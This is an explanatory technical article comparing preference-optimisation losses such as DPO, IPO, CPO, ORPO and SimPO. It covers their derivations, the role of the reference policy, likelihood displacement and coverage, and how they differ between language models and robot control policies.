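# Why preference optimisation losses behave differently outside language models

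## Preference pairs, policies and the losses compared

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two outputs from the same starting point, and training then makes outputs like the chosen one more likely relative to outputs like the rejected one. Researchers developed the best-known preference losses (the functions that training minimises) for chatbots, summarisers and translation systems. Others now use them on simulated and physical robots.

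Preference losses rank differently on a chat benchmark than on a simulated robot. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared nine losses on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat replies. In one of their settings, the SimPO loss scored highest and CPO lowest. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, ran eight losses on a simulated walking robot with 30% of the labels swapped, and there CPO scored highest and SimPO lowest by a long way. The swapped labels must account for part of this difference, because SimPO also scored highest on the robot when the labels were clean. But even with clean labels, CPO came fourth of eight on the robot, compared with last of nine on text.

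### Pairs and policies

A preference pair consists of a starting point $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. In text, $x$ is a prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", with "Canberra" as the winner and "Sydney" as the loser. For a robot, $x$ is a starting state and each output is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions that follows. Alfano and colleagues used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk forward without using one of its legs. Each pair contains two runs of 1,000 steps from the same starting state. An automatic judge picks the winner by total reward, which drops sharply whenever the robot uses the forbidden leg.

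The model being trained is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given a starting point $x$. An output's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. If a language model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, the log-likelihoods are about −0.51 and −0.92. The probability of a long output is the product of many probabilities, so it is tiny. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that a computer can handle.

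How a policy produces an output, and how easily anyone can compute its log-likelihood, depends on the kind of policy. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position the network gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the program draws a token and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities, as Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write it:

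$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi(y^k \mid x, y^{<k})$$

Here $L$ is the length of the reply and $y^{<k}$ is everything before token $k$. Scoring a finished reply takes one pass through the network and a sum.

A Gaussian control policy has no vocabulary. Its network reads the robot's state, such as joint angles and velocities, and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each motor. The controller then draws each motor command $a$ from the corresponding bell curve. Ant has eight motors, so one action is eight real numbers. The log-likelihood still has a simple formula. For one motor it is

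$$\log \pi(a \mid \text{state}) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2s^2} - \log s - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last $\pi$ is the number 3.14, and the total for a trajectory is the sum over motors and time steps. Because commands vary continuously, the quantity is a probability density, which can be larger than one, unlike a token's probability.

Diffusion and flow policies, common on robot arms, use the techniques behind image generators. They start from random noise with the same dimensions as an action or a short sequence of actions. In a diffusion policy, the network repeatedly estimates the noise in the current sample and the program removes some of it, until an action remains. In a flow policy, the network outputs a velocity, and the program follows it in small steps from noise to action. Both can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right,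 whereas a single bell curve would put its mean in the middle of the obstacle. The drawback for preference training is that the network does not output a log-likelihood. Computing the exact value is slow because it depends on the whole path from noise to action, so practitioners substitute a surrogate, usually the denoising or flow-matching error. Vision-language-action models are large models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Some output actions as tokens, as language models do with words, and others generate continuous actions by diffusion or flow.

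### From comparisons to DPO

To learn from comparisons one needs some account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

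Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 5, the chance is more than 99%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The derivation below relies on this.

Preference training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on them. Roboticists call this imitation learning or behaviour cloning. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the model that generated the pairs is not available, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) making a reference by supervised fine-tuning on the winners.

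The standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its reference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only possible replies, that the reference gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 1.5 + 0.1 \log 0.25$, or about 0.23.

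The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. The KL term matters because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those in its training data. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the problem above:

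$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference and multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is out of the question for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solve the equation for the reward instead:

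$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for winner and loser. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of the observed label in terms of the policy and the reference. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be how many times as likely an output is under the policy as under the reference. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, here for a single pair:

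$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. With $\beta = 1$, the Canberra pair has a loss of 0.69 at the start, when policy and reference are identical, and 0.15 once the policy's probabilities reach 0.9 and 0.1.

Each training step on a pair raises the log-likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is weighted by how badly the policy, measured against the reference, orders the two. A pair in the wrong order gets nearly full weight, and the weight shrinks as the order improves but never reaches zero. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

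### The other losses in the same notation

Everything in the DPO loss happens through one quantity, the margin. Write

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference policy. The margin $m$ is $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for a loss that uses a reference and plain $\Delta_\theta$ for one that does not. The losses below then share a common form, with small departures that the text notes as they come:

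$$\mathcal{L} = f(m) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The function $f$ is the preference part. The second part is a supervised term, the ordinary imitation loss on the winner, and losses without it have $\lambda = 0$. DPO is one of these, with $f(m) = \log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$, which is the formula above rewritten.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, pointed out that deciding which of two outputs is better is a classification problem, and that the choices for $f$ include the logistic, squared and hinge functions statisticians have long used for classification. The three differ most once a pair is already in the right order. With $\beta = 1$ and a target margin of 1 for the squared and hinge functions, consider a pair whose margin has reached 3. The logistic function has a slope of about −0.05, so training still widens the gap slowly. The hinge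 function is flat, so the pair no longer affects training. The squared function has a slope of +4, so training pulls the margin back down.

**IPO** uses the squared function:

$$f(m) = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad \lambda = 0$$

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the loss in this form in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. Like $\beta$, the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference, and $\tau = 0.1$ sets a target margin of 5. The loss was motivated by a concern about DPO that Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer one output to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives the losing output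 zero probability however large the KL penalty is. Real data can show such a unanimous preference by chance, because with one or two labels per pair, an output that people prefer 80% of the time may well have won every recorded comparison. Azar and colleagues replaced the reward in the objective with the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one, and this leads to the squared loss with its finite target.

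**SLiC-HF** uses the hinge, and the name covers two different losses. In the original, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, left the reference out of the margin and added a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; \delta - \Delta_\theta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^\dagger \mid x)$$

The target $y^\dagger$ can differ from the winner of the pair. Zhao and colleagues tried both the example text from supervised fine-tuning and the best-ranked of several samples from the model, and found little difference. The resulting summaries beat human-written ones in 86.2% and 85.5% of cases respectively, as judged by a ranking model. The supervised term keeps the policy near its starting point, roughly as a KL penalty would, but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

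A few months later Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, put the reference back:

$$f(m) = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta m), \qquad m = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \lambda = 0$$

This version is DPO with a hinge in place of the logistic curve. It omits the supervised term because that term did not improve results significantly. Tang and colleagues and Calandriello and colleagues use "SLiC" to mean this normalised version, while Meng and colleagues and Alfano and colleagues list the original, with the winner as the supervised target. The versions differ in both the reference and the supervised term, the two features that later comparisons try to isolate, so a result for "SLiC" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the study used.

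**CPO** began in machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, objected to the cost of DPO, which has to store two models and run both on every pair. If the reference gives every output the same probability, its terms cancel and nobody needs to store it. They added a supervised term to keep the policy close to the winners:

$$f(m) = \log(1 + e^{-\beta m}), \qquad m = \Delta_\theta, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

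Later authors treat $\lambda$ as adjustable. Xu and colleagues also proved that the preference part is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss. However, the reference in that DPO loss is an ideal policy that matches the distribution of winners exactly, whereas DPO in practice uses a fine-tuned checkpoint. The theorem therefore does not show that CPO approximates ordinary DPO with less computation.

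**ORPO** merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had noticed a side effect of supervised fine-tuning: when they trained a small language model on winners only, the log-likelihood of the losers rose alongside. Their remedy was a mild penalty on the loser during fine-tuning itself. Let $p(y)$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a reply, that is, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$ with $|y|$ the number of tokens. Then

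$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

ORPO differs from the common form in two ways. The constant $\lambda$ multiplies the preference term instead of the supervised one, and Hong and colleagues kept it between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. ORPO also compares odds, $p/(1-p)$, so its loss is not strictly a function of the margin, though it comes close to one when $p$ is small. *RainbowPO* (2024) groups ORPO with CPO as a reference-free loss with a supervised term, and counts its averaging over tokens as a form of length regularisation. Alfano and colleagues' version of ORPO for robots omits that averaging and computes the odds from the likelihood of the whole trajectory.

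**SimPO** has neither a reference nor a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO is a logistic loss on the length-averaged margin, with a target $\gamma$ that the margin, scaled by $\beta$, should exceed. In all four of their main set-ups, Meng and colleagues got good results with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. They argued against using a reference because a model generates text from its own likelihoods alone. A policy can satisfy DPO on a pair and still give the loser a higher likelihood, if the reference favoured the loser strongly enough. After DPO training, the winner had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of their training pairs. Longer replies have lower total likelihood, and dividing by length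 removes this bias. When Meng and colleagues left the division out, the model drifted towards long, poor replies. SimPO does not explicitly limit how far the policy can move, so it relies on a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of large language models to retain what they have already learned.

That bias disappears when both outputs have the same length, as in the 1,000-step robot pairs. Dividing both log-likelihoods by 1,000 only rescales $\beta$, so SimPO becomes CPO with a target margin $\gamma$ added and the supervised term removed.

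| Loss | Shape of the preference part | Reference policy | Supervised term | Length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | Yes | No | No |
| IPO | Squared | Yes | No | No |
| SLiC-HF, original | Hinge | No | Yes, on a chosen target | No |
| SLiC, normalised | Hinge | Yes | No | No |
| CPO | Logistic | No | Yes, on the winner | No |
| ORPO | Logistic, on log odds | No | Yes, on the winner | Yes |
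| SimPO | Logistic, with a target margin | No | No | Yes |

The table compares only the loss formulas and leaves out the rest of the training process. DPO and IPO have no supervised term, but they normally start from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, and their losses depend on that fine-tuning through the reference.

### One action or a thousand

Studies of text usually treat a whole reply as a single action. Azar and colleagues explicitly model the problem as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, makes one choice, and the episode ends. Each token affects later ones only because it becomes part of the text that the model reads next, and nothing outside the model intervenes between the first token and the last.

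When a robot acts, the simulator or the physical world determines the next state. Alfano and colleagues therefore describe their task as a Markov decision process, with a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$, and a transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that the learner does not know. They score a trajectory by the product of its action probabilities, $\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and leave out the transition probabilities. This does not change a loss that uses a reference policy, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel from the margin.

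The derivation of DPO may not apply outside language models, because its closed-form solution assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any output. A language model can do that, at least in principle, because it chooses every token, whereas a robot chooses only its actions. If the physics is deterministic, the starting state and the actions fix the whole trajectory, and the argument still holds. If transitions are random, the policy cannot make a lucky trajectory more likely than the physics allows, so it may be unable to produce the distribution in the closed-form solution.

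Small errors also have different effects in robotics. A preference dataset covers only the states in its recorded trajectories. A motor command slightly off the recorded one puts the robot in a slightly different state, from which it must choose its next command. After hundreds of steps, it may reach a state that no pair in the dataset covers. Text generation can drift in a similar way, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a walking robot that misplaces a foot may fall, while a chatbot can usually still finish its answer after an oddly worded sentence.

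A label comparing two Ant runs covers 1,000 actions, or 8,000 motor commands, in each run, and does not identify which of them decided the outcome. One assumption about how such labels arise is the Bradley-Terry model applied to total reward. Some work on control instead uses the regret model of preferences, which scores a stretch of behaviour by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones.

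## Theory: what the reference policy adds to each loss

The reference policy is frozen, so its log-likelihoods stay the same throughout training. For any one pair, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed number, and the margin in DPO and IPO is the policy's own log-ratio $\Delta_\theta$ with that number subtracted. The gradient of the DPO loss shows what the subtraction does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

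The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$, sets the direction in which the parameters move, and it does not contain the reference. The reference affects only the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$, a number between 0 and 1. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = 0$, the formula is the gradient of a reference-free logistic loss, such as the preference part of CPO. In IPO, $\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$ is multiplied by $2(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})$ instead. This factor is zero at $\Delta_\theta = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \tfrac{1}{2\tau}$, so the reference helps set the value of $\Delta_\theta$ at which the gradient vanishes.

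Suppose $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -4$, so the loser is about 55 times as likely as the winner under the reference. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and reference agree. When $\Delta_\theta$ has risen to −1, the weight is only 0.05, although the policy still makes the loser 2.7 times as likely as the winner. A reference-free logistic loss has a weight of 0.73 at the same point.

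| Reference log-ratio $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ | DPO weight at $\Delta_\theta = -1$, with $\beta = 1$ | $\Delta_\theta$ at which IPO stops, with $\tau = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.05 | −2 |
| 0 (equivalent to no reference) | 0.73 | 2 |
| +4 | 0.99 | 6 |

The reference can still change the direction of an update in two ways. IPO pulls a pair back once it has passed the stopping point, so the reference reverses the step for pairs between the old and new stopping points. A training batch also adds up the gradients of many pairs, so by changing their weights, the reference changes which pairs dominate the sum and therefore the direction of the whole update.

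Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the early fading of the weight "premature satisfaction". They measured $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ on a standard chat dataset for three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It was negative on about 45% of pairs even for the strongest version, which had already been trained with SimPO. Some of these values may be negative only because the winner is longer, since total log-likelihood falls with length. They replace $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. On chat benchmarks, this gave an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO.

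The early fading is a fault only if we trust the labels more than the reference. DPO derives from a KL-regularised problem whose optimum is $\Delta_\theta = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + (r_w - r_l)/\beta$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of winner and loser. With a reward gap of 2, $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -4$, the best policy has $\Delta_\theta = -2$ and still produces the loser more often, so under this objective training should stop there.

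### When every label agrees

The margin also makes the IPO authors' worry about unanimous labels concrete. If a share $p$ of raters choose the winner, the average DPO loss on the pair is lowest at

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 14 for $p = 0.8$ and 46 for $p = 0.99$, but it has no finite value for $p = 1$. With one label per pair, the observed $p$ is always 1, so the logistic loss keeps pushing the margin up for as long as training lasts, and the KL constraint stops binding. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that $\beta$ can change how fast the optimiser approaches the degenerate solution but not where it ends up.

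With two possible outputs, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, the best policy under IPO gives the winner a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. That is 0.99 for $\tau = 0.1$, 0.62 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.51 for $\tau = 10$, so $\tau$ does control how far the policy moves from the reference. Under DPO the probability is 1 at every regularisation strength. Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference by optimising three-output policies for 18,000 steps on a dataset that ranked the outputs consistently. DPO put all the probability on the top output at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when regularisation was strong. These toy policies have a separate parameter for each output and train for a very long time. A large network shares parameters between outputs and is usually trained on each pair only a few times, so it may stop well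 short of the optimum.

IPO's finite target comes from its squared loss, and the reference policy only shifts that target. SimPO and the preference part of CPO use the logistic loss without a reference, and like DPO they keep pushing the margin between preferred and rejected outputs up without limit. The original SLiC-HF also has no reference, but it stops pushing once the margin reaches its target $\delta$. Because IPO and DPO use the reference in the same way, IPO's advantage over DPO is evidence about the shape of the loss.

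### Whether the reference works as a leash

IPO holds the log-ratio between two outputs near its reference value. The argument above therefore seems to support the usual account, that the reference keeps the policy close to its starting point, but the policy can move far from there without changing this ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) shows that multiplying the policy's probabilities for winner and loser by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, because the number cancels. Both log-likelihoods could fall by 20, making each output about 500 million times less likely, without changing the DPO or IPO loss on that pair.

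Azar and colleagues include an example of this. There are three outputs, the reference gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only the first two. Suppose IPO's target makes the first output twice as likely as the second. The policies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.002, 0.001, 0.997) both meet the target exactly, so they have the same loss. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.20 and 1.08, and the second policy almost always produces the third output, which nobody has rated. The theorem that IPO has a unique solution excludes such cases by assuming that the data cover every output the reference can produce.

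Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. Fisch and colleagues give an extreme example for DPO, in which no output appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for each output. Any policy that gives every loser zero probability and every winner some probability, however small, then minimises the DPO loss, even if almost all the probability goes to outputs outside the dataset.

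In practice, policies often stay near the reference, more likely because they start there than because the loss includes it. A small learning rate and a short training run limit how far the parameters can move, with or without a reference in the loss. The reference model is both the starting point for training and an offset in the loss, so removing it from the loss removes only the offset.

### When the winner's likelihood falls

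Underdetermination means that the loss permits both likelihoods to fall. Whether they actually do depends on the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods with respect to the parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small DPO step changes them by approximately

$$\text{winner: } C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \text{loser: } C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$$

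The positive constant $C$ combines the step size, $\beta$ and the DPO weight. The difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows or stays the same. But the winner's likelihood falls whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's gradient to be longer. If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the winner changes by $-0.6C$ and the loser by $-2.4C$. If the winner's gradient is sufficiently longer, both likelihoods rise instead. The reference enters only through $C$, so it can change how fast the winner's likelihood falls on a given pair but cannot make it rise.

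In text, the gradients of two replies align when the replies share words. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse two replies that differ in one token in the middle. Under their assumptions, a DPO step leaves the likelihood of the tokens before the difference unchanged, makes the winner's differing token more likely, and makes the identical tokens after it less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more the winner's overall likelihood falls. They also prove that the winner becomes more likely when each reply is a single token, but this proof assumes that only the model's last layer is trained.

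In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) let the earlier layers change too, and then even single-token winners can become less likely. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winners' log-likelihood during successful training. They explain it through the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens. A DPO step moves the model's internal state along the winner's vector minus the loser's. In an invented example, the vectors are (3, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−3, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along (0, −1), which leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". The part of the meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels out, so probability moves to tokens whose vectors point along the remaining difference. Razin and colleagues observed this reversal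 in real language models.

Displacement can also be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe three outputs with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each starting at a probability of one third. Suppose the first output is the best but is missing from the dataset, which ranks the second above the third. Training shifts weight towards the first feature, and after a moderate shift the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second output has become less likely, even though it is the preferred one in the data, because the policy has correctly extrapolated to the better first output. If the first output were the worst instead, the same data would produce the same probabilities, so the loss value alone cannot show whether displacement has helped.

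### Remedies and their costs

A supervised term raises the winner's likelihood directly. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2, CPO with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a weight of 0.5 now raises the winner's log-likelihood by 0.97 per unit of step size, but it raises the loser's by 1.48, so the margin shrinks. This side effect led Hong and colleagues to design ORPO, and it is strongest for the similar pairs that cause displacement. A supervised term also imitates the winner regardless of its quality, so it suits data with good winners better than data in which the winner was only the less bad of two failures.

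The supervised term can also take its target from the reference's own training data, as Jiang and colleagues do. It then penalises the policy for giving low probability to what the reference learned to produce. This approach needs the original data but no second model in memory. DPO-Positive, one of the variants that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse, instead adds a penalty only when the winner's likelihood drops below its reference value, so the reference restrains an individual likelihood, but only against falling.

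Guo and colleagues repair the reference term itself. They start from the DPO loss averaged over all pairs that a sampling distribution $\mu$ can produce, and show that it has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\beta\log\rho(y_1)-\beta\log\rho(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

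Here $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random alternative, minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is a Bernoulli distribution with success probability $q$. The first part raises the probability of good outputs and lowers that of bad ones. The second is a regulariser that uses no labels and is smallest when the ratio $\rho$ of policy probability to reference probability is the same for every output. If $\mu$ covers all outputs, that happens only when the policy and reference are identical. Ordinary DPO evaluates the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, where the probabilities of the winner and loser can fall together without penalty.

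Their method, PRO, adds one artificial output that stands for everything outside the dataset. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled outputs, so computing it takes no extra sampling. If the probabilities of the winner and loser both fall, the artificial output's probability must rise, and the regulariser penalises the imbalance. At the optimum, the ratio of an output's probability to its reference probability is higher than that of the unobserved outputs if its score is positive, and lower if its score is negative. For a single pair, the winner ends up above its reference probability, because the ratios average to one under the reference and the winner's is the largest.

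PRO has an additional constant $\alpha$ that sets the strength of the regulariser, and an optimum is guaranteed to exist only if $\alpha$ is large enough. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good examples from a dataset of single rated replies, tuning $\alpha$ raised the win rate from 5.57% to 57.21%. PRO also doesn't determine how probability is split among unobserved outputs. It subtracts from one, which makes sense for probabilities but not for the densities of continuous actions, and this matters for using PRO on robots.

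Another remedy brings back the reward model that DPO had removed. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older procedure resists unanimous labels because reward models in practice underfit them and return finite rewards. Fisch and colleagues use this by training a reward model first and then fitting the policy to its reward differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\big[\log\rho(y_1) - \log\rho(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

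Each pair gets its own finite target, whereas IPO uses the same target for all pairs. The loss still depends only on a margin, so it determines the policy only if the pairs cover all possible outputs. Because it is uncertain which reward model to fit, Fisch and colleagues add, in some versions, a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which grows when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference produces. In a summarisation test whose training labels favoured short summaries more than the evaluation did, the distilled versions beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data the gain was slight, with the best version beating the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. Distillation requires training an additional model, and the policy inherits that model's errors.

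Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add a KL penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, which include outputs outside the dataset. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. This penalty is closest to the usual account, in which the reference limits how far the policy can move, and it requires generating outputs throughout training.

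### Coverage, curvature and the base policy

Song and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DPO when the data has global coverage, meaning that no policy can make any output more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. Without global coverage, a policy can fit the rewards almost perfectly and still fail. Suppose the reference produces only two of three possible outputs, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the rewards implied by the policy are too low by just 0.01 on both. Each probability is then about 10% below its ideal value, and the missing 10% goes to the third output. The reference gives that output zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. In a real language model the divergence would be large rather than infinite, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO. Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage,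 which applies just to policies within a limited KL distance of the reference, because it measures the divergence on its own samples.

Choosing more carefully which outputs to compare can also improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a sampling design, computed in advance, that needs two rounds of data collection.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, reach a more favourable result under different assumptions. They treat DPO, IPO and several reference-free losses as one method with an adjustable base policy $\mu$, which is the reference for DPO and IPO and constant for CPO. Their theorem bounds the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ between a benchmark policy $\pi^*$ and the learned one. The bound gets worse as the remaining training error grows and as the data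 cover the benchmark less well, and it improves with the curvature of the loss. It rests on these assumptions:

- All log-probabilities are bounded.
- Some policy in the permitted class gives the best possible prediction for every pair at once.
- The loss is "proper", meaning that its minimiser reveals the true preference probability.
- Errors on the data limit errors on the outputs that the benchmark would produce.
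- The expected loss curves upwards around its optimum.

The two results are compatible because bounded log-probabilities rule out the zero probability in Song and colleagues' example, and because Agarwal and colleagues measure the divergence in the opposite direction. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is only 0.1 in Song and colleagues' example, so a policy can be close to the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues' measure and still produce outputs that nobody has rated a tenth of the time. That may be tolerable in a chatbot but may not be in a machine that can break things.

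The base policy determines the benchmark but does not appear in the bound. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the loss is logistic, using the reference as the base makes the benchmark the reference reweighted by reward, as in the derivation of DPO. With a constant base, the benchmark depends on reward alone, so two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely even if one is ordinary prose and the other is a string that no competent writer would produce. The best theoretical argument for a reference is therefore that it supplies prior knowledge that the labels lack. This argument assumes that the reference has such knowledge.

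The theorem favours IPO's squared loss, which has constant curvature, over the logistic loss, whose curvature shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter model. By the end of training, the average margin was about 73 for the logistic loss and below 5 for the squared loss, and the quality of the logistic versions had collapsed. Removing the reference barely changed these margins; the logistic margin was 73.2 with it and 72.9 without. The margins with and without the reference are not quite the same quantity, since one has $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ subtracted, but if the reference had been restraining the policy, removing it should have made a visible difference. The reference did improve summary quality slightly but consistently under the squared loss.

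### Good, poor and random references

If the reference is a competent model, theory predicts modest differences between losses with and without it. The policy already behaves well when training starts, so it has less need for a supervised term, and the reference adds useful information where the labels do not determine which outputs are better. The choice between a logistic and a squared loss should matter more, especially in long training runs.

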